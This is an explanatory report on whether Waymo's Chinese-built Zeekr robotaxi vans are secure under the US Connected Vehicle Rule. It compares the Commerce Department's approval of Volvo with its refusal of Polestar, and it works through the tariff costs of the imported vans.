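# The security of Waymo's Chinese-built robotaxis and the US rules that apply to them

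## The question and the companies involved

Waymo runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in American cities, and passengers order them on their phones. The company's newest model, the Ojai, begins as an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds in China. Zeekr supplies a base vehicle, which has a body, battery, motor and brakes but cannot drive itself. Waymo imports the van and fits its own self-driving and communication equipment at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo announced the first public rides on 28 May 2026, for selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026).

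Steep tariffs and national security rules keep most Chinese electric cars out of the United States, according to Gizmodo. The most relevant security regulation is the Connected Vehicle Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in cars that communicate wirelessly. In June 2026, the department refused under that rule to let Polestar, an electric-car brand in the same Chinese group as Zeekr, keep selling new cars in the country.

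In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Lauren Fix (2026) asks why Waymo may use Zeekr's vans. The opinion column was published on 3 November 2026 by Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, and follows up an episode of "The Drive", a talk show co-hosted by Karl Brauer. The text under the headline gives Waymo's assurance that American technology makes the vehicles secure, followed by the question "But who is checking?" Fix thinks the subject should worry anyone who has ridden in a driverless car, and wants an exact explanation from regulators.

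Waymo's answer depends on which parts of the car matter. In Fox News' *Waymo resumes service after power outage leaves robotaxis stalled*, a spokesperson told the network that the software, sensors and computers that collect data and drive the car are "developed and installed by Waymo in America". Even if that is entirely true, it doesn't answer Fix's question, which is about who has confirmed it.

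### Who owns whom

Waymo is a subsidiary of Alphabet, the American parent company of Google. It also raises money in its own name. According to a Reuters item in KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, Waymo raised $16 billion in equity earlier in 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed $5 billion in October from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone.

The Chinese parent company is Zhejiang Geely Holding Group, usually called Geely Holding or Geely. It controls Geely Automobile Holdings, the group's publicly traded carmaker, so news reports that call Zeekr a brand of Geely Holding and those that call it an arm of Geely Automobile are both right.

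Geely Holding also controls Volvo Cars, the Swedish carmaker it bought from Ford in 2010 (Volvo trucks are made by a separate company). Polestar grew out of Volvo and is based in Sweden, but Geely Holding owns the majority of it, as Axios' *Polestar blocked from selling cars in U.S. over national security concerns* reported. Under the Connected Vehicle Rule, who controls a company matters more than where it is based, so a firm based outside China can count as Chinese-controlled if it has a dominant Chinese owner.

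Waymo, an American company, buys vehicles from Zeekr, a Geely company, under a partnership they announced in 2021, and modifies them before use. Polestar, by contrast, is a Geely company that wanted to sell its own cars to Americans. The comparison in Fix's headline is a fair question because the factories belong to the same group, but the two companies' positions under the rule differ.

Some critics worry more about the Chinese state's role than about the corporate structure. In Blaze Media's *Who makes the Waymos flooding American streets?* (2026), John Mac Ghlionn writes that Zeekr grew quickly with state backing through two investment funds, and that Chinese national security law lets the government compel any firm to hand over its data. He also treats Waymo's decision to replace the name "Zeekr" with "Ojai" in its marketing as concealment. Waymo's explanation, according to TechCrunch,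 was that Americans do not know the Zeekr brand. Either motive is possible, but the reason for the new name does not affect what is inside the van.

The point about compulsion is more serious, because even a sincere promise from Zeekr would not settle the matter. But a government can only obtain from a company what the company has or can get, so the risk depends heavily on how much access Zeekr keeps to a van after Waymo has finished work on it.

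### How a modern car works electronically

A modern car runs on dozens of small computers called control units. Each controls one or a few functions, such as braking, steering or battery charging. A control unit reads sensors, calculates a response and operates a motor, valve or switch. It runs firmware, which is software written for that device, usually by the company that made the part.

These computers have to share information. When the driver of an electric car presses the brake pedal, the motor can do some of the slowing by running as a generator, the ordinary brakes do the rest, and the brake lights come on. Several control units must coordinate this within a fraction of a second over an internal network. The most common kind is the CAN bus ("controller area network"), a pair of wires on which any connected unit can send a short message that all the others can read.

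The CAN design dates from the 1980s, when nothing outside the car could reach those wires. In the basic version, a message carries a label for its content, such as wheel speed, but no proof of which device sent it. A device with access to the right part of the network can therefore imitate another, and the brakes or steering may respond. Carmakers have since added protections. Many cars have gateways that let only certain messages pass between parts of the network, and some newer cars attach a cryptographic code to important messages. How much these protections help varies by model.

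What joins all this to the outside world is a modem, much like the one in a phone. Through it an owner can unlock the doors from an app, and the manufacturer can collect diagnostic data and send new software. In an ordinary new car the manufacturer, or a contractor, runs the servers at the other end of the connection. Whoever runs those servers has a legitimate, permanent line into the vehicle. (Cars have other radios as well, such as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, with a shorter reach.)

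A robotaxi also has a self-driving system. Cameras, radar and laser sensors feed a powerful computer, which works out where the car should go and sends commands to the control units for steering, braking and power. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver. The Ojai uses the sixth generation, which has fewer sensors than the previous one and costs less to build, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown*. The system is modular, so Waymo can move it to other vehicles.

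The Waymo Driver depends on the vehicle's control units to carry out its commands, such as steering, and to report back accurately. Axios reports that, according to Waymo, Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle, and Waymo adds the self-driving system and the connection to the outside. If so, the Ojai's two most sensitive layers are American and are installed in a Chinese-built vehicle that does the physical work.

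### The two dangers

The Commerce Department said it restricted Chinese technology in connected cars mainly because sensitive data could leave the car and someone could take control of it remotely.

Concern about the data predates the Ojai's public service. In September 2024 Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, wrote to Geely Holding and other Chinese carmakers. They warned that the Chinese Communist Party could have the companies use vehicle sensors to reach Americans' personal data and "gather information about our critical infrastructure", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Waymo Renames Its New Driverless Cars*. The senators acknowledged that these sensors also serve safety and convenience. The sensors record the road, nearby vehicles, pedestrians and the people inside the car, and the same recordings can be used for either purpose.

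A robotaxi is an extreme case because it must monitor its surroundings to work and spends its days driving around a city. In a Blaze Media essay, Mac Ghlionn calls Waymo's cars "mobile intelligence machines" that map infrastructure, catalogue faces and track movement. The essay also quotes Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst. Asked about Chinese autonomous vehicles, she answered from the point of view of someone at the Pentagon: "I know what I would do with that data."

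That explains why the data would be worth having, but the cameras and laser sensors on an Ojai belong to Waymo, an American company, and the essay never explains how their output would reach Zeekr or the Chinese government. This could happen in at least two ways. Waymo could share the data, but it denies doing so and says it gives Zeekr no passenger information, vehicle telemetry, source code or data collected by the self-driving system. The van could also contain equipment that Waymo has not noticed.

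Punjabi Jagran, an Indian newspaper, reported in October 2026 that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, calls it entirely possible that China has installed sensors that record data and send it home. She says only an examination of the vehicle could settle the matter, and she does not claim to have found such a device. Waymo rejects the concern and says its vehicles undergo security testing. Her argument is still stronger than the one about Waymo's cameras, because such sensors could send data to China without Waymo's cooperation.

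Remote control is the less common fear in the press, but perhaps the more serious one. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection, reached its internal network, and interfered with the transmission and brakes from miles away. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A manufacturer that runs a car's update servers would not need to find a flaw, as Miller and Valasek did, because it can send new firmware directly to every car of the same model at once. If a few thousand cars braked for no reason in the same minute, across several cities, it would be an attack on the road system rather than an isolated accident.

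Stealing data from a car in real time or controlling it remotely requires a connection to the car. Waymo's statement, reported by Axios, that the base vehicles arrive "disconnected" is therefore important. If it is true, Zeekr has no connection of its own to an Ojai, and anyone who wanted one would have to hide a radio in the van or get through Waymo's connection.

The security question is separate from how well the cars drive. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, which Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, traced to closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, not to any vehicle's origin.

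### How many vehicles

Waymo's commercial fleet passed 4,000 vehicles in September 2026, when the company opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the newest count, 4,488 recalled vehicles, which was every driverless vehicle Waymo had. A recall can include cars that are not yet carrying paying passengers, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

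Many of these are still Jaguar I-Paces, the white electric cars that Waymo used before the Ojai. But Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in 2024, and Gizmodo reports that Waymo took its last delivery in 2025. The planned alternative, Hyundai's Ioniq 5, was still in testing in September. For now, Waymo's growth therefore depends almost entirely on the Zeekr van. In October Waymo (2026) announced a silver version of the van with a revised interior and said that production was increasing in Mesa.

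Waymo has imported more vans than it has in service, because each one must first pass through the Mesa plant. It had imported more than 3,200 by August 2026, over 2,600 of them that year, according to the car-industry news service AutoTechInsight, citing Forbes. More than 500 were at the Mesa site that month. The research firm MoffettNathanson, which tracks shipping data, expected total imports to reach 5,000 by the end of the year. A slightly later estimate, in Punjabi Jagran, is about 5,100. Both forecasts imply that vans will arrive faster in the last months of the year than in the first eight.

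Even with a tariff that doubles its price, the van is estimated to cost Waymo much less than the Jaguar. Axios cites a TechTimes estimate that a $38,000 vehicle costs Waymo about $78,000 after duties, plus roughly $20,000 for the self-driving equipment.

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo planned to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. According to KSL, the plan included an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo had 4,488 in November, so that goal looks hard to meet, even with vans waiting in Arizona. Reaching 20,000 would take about 15,500 more vehicles than Waymo had in November. Even if Zeekr built only half of them, that would be more vans than the roughly 5,000 that MoffettNathanson expected Waymo to have imported in total by the end of 2026.

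## Why Polestar was refused and Volvo was approved

Volvo Cars is a closer match for Polestar than Waymo, which Fix's column uses as the comparison. Volvo and Polestar are both Geely brands and share a production line in South Carolina, yet the Commerce Department approved Volvo in May 2026 and refused Polestar a month later. Both needed permission because, starting with model year 2027 (model years often begin before the calendar year), the Connected Vehicle Rule bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from selling wirelessly connected cars, even if the cars contain no Chinese technology.

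### How a company gets permission

The permission, called a specific authorization, allows a company to do something the rule otherwise prohibits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers each request separately. According to eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online text of the rule, these authorizations are for cases where the risks "can be reasonably mitigated" under conditions designed for the applicant.

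An applicant must tell BIS who ultimately owns the companies involved, which connectivity hardware or software comes from Chinese-controlled companies, what that technology does and, if known, which car models will use it. The applicant must also assess how well it can keep the Chinese government from accessing the technology or influencing its design and supply. It describes its security standards and any protections it proposes, such as checking software or monitoring access to its systems. It can attach a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity, if it has one. It may not make the sales while it waits for an answer.

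BIS then considers the two dangers behind the rule, data theft and remote control, and how deeply China is involved in designing, making or supplying the technology. It may also consider other risks. It weighs these against the applicant's protections, and asks whether BIS or an outside party can verify them. BIS has 90 days to decide, but can extend the deadline by telling the applicant within that time.

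BIS can make approval conditional on audits, outside security assessments or a full inventory of a product's software and hardware components. An authorization normally lasts at least one model year, but BIS can change or withdraw it at any time. A materially false statement in the application voids the authorization from the start.

BIS informs the applicant of its decision in writing and does not publish it, so almost everything known about the Volvo and Polestar cases comes from the companies, anonymous officials, or people with an interest in the outcome.

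A company that BIS refuses has 45 days to appeal to the department's under secretary, whose decision is final within the department. The rule does not expressly require BIS to explain an initial refusal, but on appeal the under secretary must give written reasons and address the company's arguments. A company can also ask BIS at any time to reconsider because of new facts or changed circumstances.

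### The two decisions

Volvo Cars (2026) announced its authorization on 26 May, after what it called constructive discussions with the department and other US officials about its "governance, technology and data security". It mentioned no conditions in the announcement, but later said it still had to meet the rule's specifications across its American lineup (Mannes and Shepardson, *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*).

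Polestar said that day that it was still working with the authorities to meet the requirements, according to Shepardson's *Volvo Cars wins US approval to keep importing vehicles*. But unnamed US officials were already warning that Volvo's approval did not mean the administration was considering the same for other Chinese-owned carmakers, according to TTNews' *Volvo Wins U.S. Clearance Over China-Tied Vehicle Ban*.

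Polestar (2026) announced the refusal on 25 June, a day after it was issued. It covers sales from model year 2027 onwards. Polestar may still sell its existing American stock of two electric SUVs, the Polestar 3 and Polestar 4, and owners keep access to its service network. If connected cars from a Geely company are dangerous, the refusal keeps later models from adding to the danger but does not reduce the danger from Polestars already on the road, because the rule exempts cars made before model year 2027.

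Polestar was refused even though it assembled cars in the United States. Mannes and Shepardson write that the company had warned as early as 2024 that the rule would "effectively prohibit" it from selling cars in the country, including those made there.

### Polestar's complaint

Polestar says nobody has told it why it was refused. On 18 August Peter Wexler, who runs its US government affairs as well as its product and dealer operations, gave the company's account of events in a letter to dealers. The Wall Street Journal saw the letter, and CBT News' *Polestar says it was blindsided before U.S. ban, WSJ reports* describes it in detail.

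Wexler wrote that Polestar answered several rounds of questions in 2025 and that Commerce officials then indicated they were preparing to recommend approval. He said Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Polestar's management in April 2026 that it would be reasonable to expect approval if Volvo received it. Volvo received approval in May. The department did not respond to the Journal's request for comment, so this account comes only from Polestar. Even if Kessler made the remark, he was not promising approval.

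The stronger part of the complaint is about the cars. Volvo's plant in Ridgeville, near Charleston, builds the Polestar 3 and the Volvo EX90 on the same line, with nearly identical hardware and the same software. In *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*, Kothari quotes Wexler calling the EX90 "essentially the same as the Polestar 3". If BIS objected to a modem or a program in the Polestar 3, it is hard to see why it would accept the same one in an EX90.

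But BIS judges companies as well as cars. Two manufacturers can use the same software and still run separate servers, store customer data in different places and let different people send updates. Inspecting a production line would not reveal these differences. The comparison also leaves out the Polestar 4, which Renault Korea builds in Busan. An authorization can cover specified models, so BIS could in principle have approved the Polestar 3 alone. Neither BIS nor Polestar has said whether that option came up.

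Polestar also says it offered several times to discuss protections, including audits, independent cybersecurity assessments, and limits on where it stored data and who could see it. The rule allows BIS to impose conditions like these. But an offer to discuss them is not a finished plan, and the details are not public.

Polestar has told the department that treating it differently from Volvo is "contrary to law", but it chose not to appeal. If the refusal notice was dated the day of the decision, the 45 days for an appeal ended on 8 August, ten days before Wexler's letter. An appeal was the only procedure in the rule that would have obliged the department to give the reasons Polestar was still asking for. The decision not to appeal makes Polestar's complaint less persuasive, but it does not excuse the department's failure to give reasons. The procedure for specific authorizations does not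 prevent BIS from explaining a refusal privately to the company.

### Possible explanations

The government has not confirmed any explanation. The one that best fits the regulation is that Volvo showed a clearer separation between its American data and its Chinese owner. Volvo's statement supports this, since it said its talks included data security and governance. In March its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, told Bloomberg that Volvo had to show that "U.S. customer data isn't transferred to China", according to TTNews.

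Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican and former car dealer, went further in July, saying that Volvo had met an "exhaustive and tough" list of government requirements and that Polestar chose not to, according to Carscoops' *$25M Dealer Lawsuit Says Polestar Rigged Its Own US Ban* (2026). Wexler's account of a year of questions and offers contradicts him. There is some evidence that Volvo satisfied BIS about its data, but only Moreno's remark suggests that Polestar's arrangements were worse.

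Ownership alone cannot explain the difference, because Geely Holding owns the majority of both companies, and its founder, Li Shufu, effectively controls both, according to TTNews' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models*. Geely's influence may be stronger at Polestar, which has needed repeated injections of money from Geely and Li. A company that relies on its owner for cash may find it harder to resist that owner's demands, though this is an inference. In July, Carscoops' *Volvo Fought The US Ban And Won. Polestar Isn't Even Trying* (2026) reported that BIS had cited Polestar's Chinese ownership and technology, but it gave no source, and the report conflicts with Polestar's statement that it received no explanation.

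Control of the board may also help explain the different outcomes, because the rule treats board representation as one way of controlling a company. No public evidence shows that BIS compared the two boards. Polestar (2026) announced on 26 August that Arek Nowinski, a Volvo Cars executive, was joining its board, but this was two months after the refusal and cannot have affected it.

Volvo's importance to the American economy is easier to document. The company says it has invested more than $1.3 billion in its South Carolina plant and created over 2,000 jobs there, and that its 281 American dealers employ about 11,500 people. It sold 121,600 cars in the United States in 2025, about 21 times Polestar's 5,747. Refusing Volvo would have put the plant at risk, while a Volvo spokesperson said the refusal of Polestar did not change Volvo's plans to build two more models there.

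We can only guess whether any of this influenced BIS. The Next Web's *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* (2026) suggests that Volvo's longer presence in America and separate corporate structure may have helped, but offers no evidence. The risks and protections named in the rule do not include jobs or investment. If those decided the matter, the department was using a security review partly for economic policy.

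Volvo also had better political help. Benjamin Dousa, Sweden's foreign trade minister, said he travelled to Washington with Samuelsson and did what he could to get Volvo its licence. "But Polestar has not asked for help," he added. The quotation appears in *AFS Client Sues Polestar, Drawing National Media Attention*, a page by ArentFox Schiff, the law firm representing a dealer that is suing Polestar, although Kothari also reports the minister's remarks. The remarks show that the two companies' lobbying differed, but not that this explains why only Volvo was approved.

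Other political theories have less evidence behind them. US officials denied that Volvo's approval was connected to President Trump's visit to Beijing that spring. The Autopian's *Two Car Companies Make The Same Car* suggests that Polestar was given up to keep Volvo, but itself calls this a conspiracy theory.

Prestige Imports, a New Jersey dealer suing for at least $25 million, alleges instead that Polestar wanted to leave the US, had planned its exit for two years and manoeuvred the government into a ban. Moreno has claimed that Polestar was losing $30,000 to $35,000 on every car it sold in America, which, if true, would give it a motive to leave.

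Both sides of that case have a financial interest in the answer. Under New Jersey law, a manufacturer generally needs good cause and 60 days' notice to end a dealer's franchise. Polestar reportedly told Prestige in July that the government restriction was beyond its control. That defence would be much weaker if Polestar had wanted the ban. Wexler's letter, too, went to dealers who were demanding answers after one of them had sued.

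Before June, Polestar showed little sign of planning to leave the American market. In February it announced new models for that market, and in March Volvo said it would concentrate all production of the Polestar 3 in South Carolina. Prestige regards such assurances as part of the deception. Still, a wish to leave is a much better explanation for Polestar's decision not to appeal than for BIS's refusal. Polestar may have submitted a weak application, but BIS still made the decision.

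### The argument over case-by-case review

Several critics object less to the restriction on Chinese technology than to the way the department applied it. Feder (2026), in *Feds Killed Polestar and Spared Volvo. That Should Terrify You*, argues that the government is choosing which companies stay in business "without clear logic". Electrek calls the refusal a dangerous precedent in the headline of *Polestar barred from US over the Chinese connected vehicle rule*. Even Kjell Bergh, who heads a Minnesota dealership for Volvo, the approved brand, finds the precedent troubling and wonders who will be next, according to *Borton Volvo's Kjell Bergh reacts to Polestar ban; USMCA limbo* (2026).

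Other carmakers cannot tell from the result how it bears on their own applications. Mannes and Shepardson report that Ford and others are also seeking authorizations for models they have sold in America for years. These companies could check where they keep their own data if that was why BIS refused Polestar, but most of them could ignore the refusal if the reason was Polestar's relationship with Geely.

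There is still a good case for reviewing each company individually. A ban on every Chinese-controlled manufacturer would also have removed Volvo, along with a factory and a dealer network that employ thousands of Americans. An automatic exemption for cars assembled in the United States would be too lenient, because any Chinese carmaker could qualify by opening a factory there, and a factory's location does not determine who can read a car's data or update its software. Regulators can establish that only by examining each company, and they might reasonably reach different decisions about two companies with the same owner.

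Some secrecy is defensible because applications can contain trade secrets and descriptions of a car's weak points, which would be useful to an attacker. But BIS could protect those details and still publish a sentence or two on whether a refusal concerned the technology, the company's governance or missing information. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether BIS found a problem with the car or with Polestar as a company. A problem with the car might also matter for other Geely-built vehicles, such as Waymo's.

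### Since the refusal

Polestar immediately said it would not appeal. By late July it had also ruled out going to court or asking the department to reconsider, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Surprisingly Polestar Won't Fight Leaving The U.S* (Reynolds, 2026). The company is concentrating on Europe, which accounts for nearly 80% of its sales, and has offered discounts of up to $25,000 to clear its American stock.

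The United States accounted for about 6% of Polestar's sales in 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the refusal put about $250 million of 2027 revenue at risk, roughly 5% of the group's total. The refusal has hurt the 32 American dealerships more. One owner, Matthew Haiken, told the Journal that he had put "millions" into a new Polestar showroom in New Jersey before stopping construction in June.

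The ban was still in place in October, when Polestar reported slightly higher quarterly sales (BNN Bloomberg, *EV maker Polestar logs slightly higher quarterly sales as U.S. ban looms*, 2026). At the end of November the company reported another large loss, which Hill attributed mostly to its difficulties in the United States (*Polestar reports another massive loss*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that Polestar had appealed or sued the department, or that the department had reconsidered its refusal or given an official reason for it.

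## How a van built in China becomes a Waymo robotaxi

Waymo says the Ojai's base vehicle leaves Zeekr's factory unable to communicate with the outside world. A new Polestar, by contrast, ships with a working modem and Polestar's own software. Most of Waymo's security case depends on that difference.

### From Sweden to Ningbo to Arizona

In December 2021, Waymo (2021) announced that it would put the Waymo Driver into a version of a new electric Zeekr, designed in Sweden for driverless taxi services. For passengers, it advertised a flat floor, a low step, and no pillar between the front and back doors. Waymo also expected to remove the steering wheel and pedals one day. In *Written Testimony* (2026) for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, was still asking Congress to drop the federal safety requirement for manual controls in vehicles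 designed to drive themselves.

Zeekr assembles the base vehicle in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai. Production began in December 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Waymo Ojai*. Zeekr makes the van only for Waymo, but it shares a lot of hardware with other Zeekr models, according to *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name* (George, 2026).

The vans then cross the Pacific by ship. Forbes counted them using bills of lading, the documents that list a ship's cargo, at the Port of Los Angeles, according to MarkLines' *Waymo has over 3,200 Ojai robotaxis in U.S., prepares for expansion*. From there they go to Mesa, near Phoenix, where Waymo adds its own equipment with Magna, a Canadian company that makes parts and assembles vehicles for other brands. Transport Topics calls this work final assembly. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) calls the site a factory and says the company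 is working toward a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year. In October Waymo called it a "driver integration plant", which is a better description because the body, battery and motors arrive from China already built.

Waymo still needs permission to carry passengers in a finished Ojai. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the van for driverless service on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). In that letter, dated 28 January, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo could not use the van for paid driverless rides in the state until the commission agreed.

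Waymo's employees had been riding in driverless Ojais for months when the company invited the first members of the public to ride for free on 28 May. In early August Waymo said only that "more than 100" of the vans were in service, out of the thousands it had imported. By 21 August California had cleared the Ojai for paid rides, as Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026) reported, and Waymo had opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Electrek. Both the tariff and the security rules had changed in the more than four and a half years since the partnership was announced.

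### Which parts come from Zeekr and which from Waymo

Zeekr builds the van's platform, body, battery and motors, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time*. The article also says the van reportedly has an 800-volt electrical system for fast charging and a battery of about 76 kilowatt-hours.

The brakes and steering come with the van too. Since before the Ojai, Waymo has generally bought vehicles that already have their safety certification and asked the manufacturer for redundant brakes and steering, so that a backup can still stop or turn the car if one system fails. All of this equipment depends on control units and their firmware, so a certified vehicle has to arrive with a fair amount of software already installed.

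The Ojai vans must have some software when they leave China. *Waymo Ojai* describes three recalls in February 2025, all for the same single van, and Zeekr's repairs included a software update. InsideEVs writes that the vans come without Chinese telematics (equipment through which a car exchanges data with distant servers) or connected systems that would break US rules. Gadget Review's *Meet Ojai, Waymo's New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* is less careful and summarises Waymo's position as meaning that the vans cross the ocean with "no telematics, no software" and no ability to collect data.

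The makers of the control units are not publicly known. Carmakers usually buy brake and steering controllers from specialist suppliers, so some of the Ojai's could come from European or American companies. There is also no public account of whether Waymo replaces any of the units in Mesa, rewrites their firmware, or leaves them unchanged. This is probably the most important gap in what we know about the van's security, because these parts physically move and stop it.

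Much of what Waymo adds is on the outside of the van. Workers in Mesa fit 13 cameras, four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), six radars and external microphones. The Jaguar has more than twice as many cameras. Chris Bonelli, a Waymo spokesman, told George that better technology makes up for having fewer cameras on the new van. The sensors have heaters and small wipers because Waymo wants to operate in snow.

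Waymo also installs its self-driving software, the Waymo Driver, along with the computers that run it and the connectivity hardware, which would include the cellular modem. InsideEVs describes all of this hardware as Waymo's own. We can tell from this that Waymo designed the system and put it in the van, but not where every component was made.

Peña's testimony has the same limitation. Peña told senators that Waymo's self-driving technology is "designed and manufactured in Silicon Valley", and that the company fits vehicles in Mesa with "American-designed hardware and software". Both statements could be true even if the cameras contain foreign image sensors or lenses. The public record does not show where Waymo gets the parts inside its cameras, lidars and radars, or who supplies the modem. The missing information matters more for the modem than for a lens, because the modem connects the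 car to the outside world.

The cabin is harder to divide into Zeekr's parts and Waymo's. It has three screens, on which passengers can change the temperature and the music, and the silver version announced in October adds new seats and a wireless phone charger. Waymo's announcements do not identify who makes the screens or the electronics behind them. The heating and cooling are presumably Zeekr's, since the van arrives with its body complete. If so, Waymo's software must exchange messages with Zeekr's equipment when a passenger changes the temperature.

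### What Waymo says about security

At the Senate hearing in February, Senator Moreno pointed out that Peña was warning of a race with China while Waymo was using a Chinese vehicle, according to Carscoops. Waymo says that the base vehicles arrive stripped down and disconnected, and that it installs its own American driving system in Arizona. After the Polestar decision in June, a Waymo spokesman said carmakers have no access to Waymo's software, Axios reported.

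Waymo has also consistently supported the Connected Vehicle Rule. Days after the department issued it in January 2025, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said that the company had filed comments in favour of the rule and did not expect it to affect the Zeekr vans, as reported in *Waymo says its China-made, next-gen vehicle platform is still a go*. Peña's testimony endorsed the rule's ban on Chinese self-driving software. Waymo therefore settled on its account before Polestar's refusal, though this does not prove that the vans are secure.

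Waymo says that the van arrives disconnected and that Zeekr cannot get into Waymo's system. The first assurance applies only until Waymo connects the van in Mesa, and after that the second is the one that matters. Neither covers the firmware already inside the brakes, steering and battery, so both could be true without settling what that firmware can do.

In a short explanation of how it protects its cars against hackers, Waymo writes that steering, braking and controllers "are designed to be isolated from outside communication". It says it also designs the computers that decide how the car moves, and the detailed maps stored on board, to be protected from the car's wireless systems. The Waymo Driver does not need a constant wireless connection to operate safely, so someone who jams the signal should not be able to make the car drive dangerously.

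Separating the radio from the controls is a sound approach because a well-designed barrier between them makes an attack like the 2015 Jeep hack much harder.

Still, the driving system can't be completely "isolated", because software updates and guidance from remote staff have to reach it. Waymo changes the software on its cars after they enter service, and Peña testified that every update goes through an internal safety review first. Remote staff guide the cars in confusing situations but do not steer them, and some of these staff work outside the United States. At the hearing, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said this arrangement created "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. Peña replied that Waymo looks for vulnerabilities and assesses risks. How much protection the isolation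 gives depends on how Waymo secures the connections that carry updates and guidance.

Markey's objection would apply equally to a Waymo built in Michigan, because it doesn't concern Zeekr. Waymo's explanation describes the company's technology in general and addresses only attackers outside the car, so it doesn't cover a Zeekr control unit, which is already inside, on the same side of the barrier as the brakes.

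### What the duty adds to the price

The US tariff on an imported car is a percentage of its declared value. The declared value of the Ojai's base vehicle is about $38,000, according to Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet*, which relies on reporting by Forbes. Carscoops gives the van's price in China as $39,000, so the declared value doesn't look suspiciously low.

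Reports differ on the tariff rate. Carscoops and MarkLines give 127.5%, while AutoTechInsight and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) give 102.5%. Carscoops and AutoTechInsight give different figures even though both cite Forbes.

The two figures differ because only the higher one includes the 25% tariff that the Trump administration imposed on imported cars in April 2025. The lower figure, 102.5%, is the ordinary American duty of 2.5% on an imported car plus a separate tariff on Chinese electric cars, which the Biden administration raised to 100% in September 2024. Adding the 25% tariff brings the total to 127.5%. The higher rate is therefore the better one to use for the vans that arrived in 2026, which are most of them. The rate on earlier vans may have been different, and Waymo's actual payments are not public.

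A 127.5% duty adds $48,450 to the price of a $38,000 van, for a total of $86,450 on arrival. The TechTimes estimate of about $78,000, which Axios repeated, implies a duty of roughly 105%, but that rate doesn't appear in any of these reports. The estimate probably leaves out the 2025 tariff, since a $38,500 van would cost $77,963 at the older rate of 102.5%.

| | At 102.5% | At 127.5% |
|---|---|---|
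| Declared value | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Duty | $38,950 | $48,450 |
| Cost on arrival | $76,950 | $86,450 |
| Self-driving equipment (estimate) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $96,950 | $106,450 |

These totals are rough. Forbes puts the self-driving equipment at about $25,000, which would raise the total at the current rate to $111,450. Morgan Stanley estimates that a complete Ojai costs around $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. That estimate may include costs that the sum leaves out, such as shipping and the work in Mesa.

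Any of these figures is well below the $200,000 or so that analysts estimate for a Jaguar robotaxi. All of the saving comes from the self-driving equipment. After duty at the current rate, the Zeekr van costs over $11,000 more than the Jaguar without Waymo's equipment, which The Next Web puts at $75,000. Subtracting that $75,000 from the Jaguar robotaxi's estimated cost leaves about $125,000 for the older equipment and its installation, compared with $20,000 to $25,000 for the new equipment. Waymo could save a similar amount with any similarly priced vehicle that could carry the new system.

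The date of the partnership explains much of the choice of a Zeekr. In 2021, the duty on a Chinese electric car was 27.5%, made up of the ordinary 2.5% and a 25% tariff on Chinese goods. At that rate, the same $38,000 van would have cost $48,450 on arrival, far less than a Jaguar. Tariff increases since then have added $38,000 to the cost of each van.

Waymo had spent years on the design by the time the tariffs rose, which CleanTechnica gives as the reason it uses the vans "tariffs or not". Ordinary cars also make awkward taxis. The Ojai has sliding doors, more room than the Jaguar, braille labels, and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in and out. Without the van, Waymo would have had to give up these features or wait for another manufacturer to develop something similar, while the supply of Jaguars was running out.

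Waymo can also afford the duty. It comes to about $126 million at the current rate for the roughly 2,600 vans that had arrived in 2026 by August, less than 1% of the $16 billion in equity that Waymo raised earlier in the year.

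## Whether the rule reaches Waymo's vehicles

The Connected Vehicle Rule applies to Waymo but probably does not stop it from using the Ojai, provided the vans arrive in the condition Waymo describes. The ban that stopped Polestar is aimed at Chinese-controlled companies, and Waymo isn't one. Waymo must keep Chinese software out of the systems that connect and drive its cars, and in a few years it must also keep out Chinese connectivity hardware.

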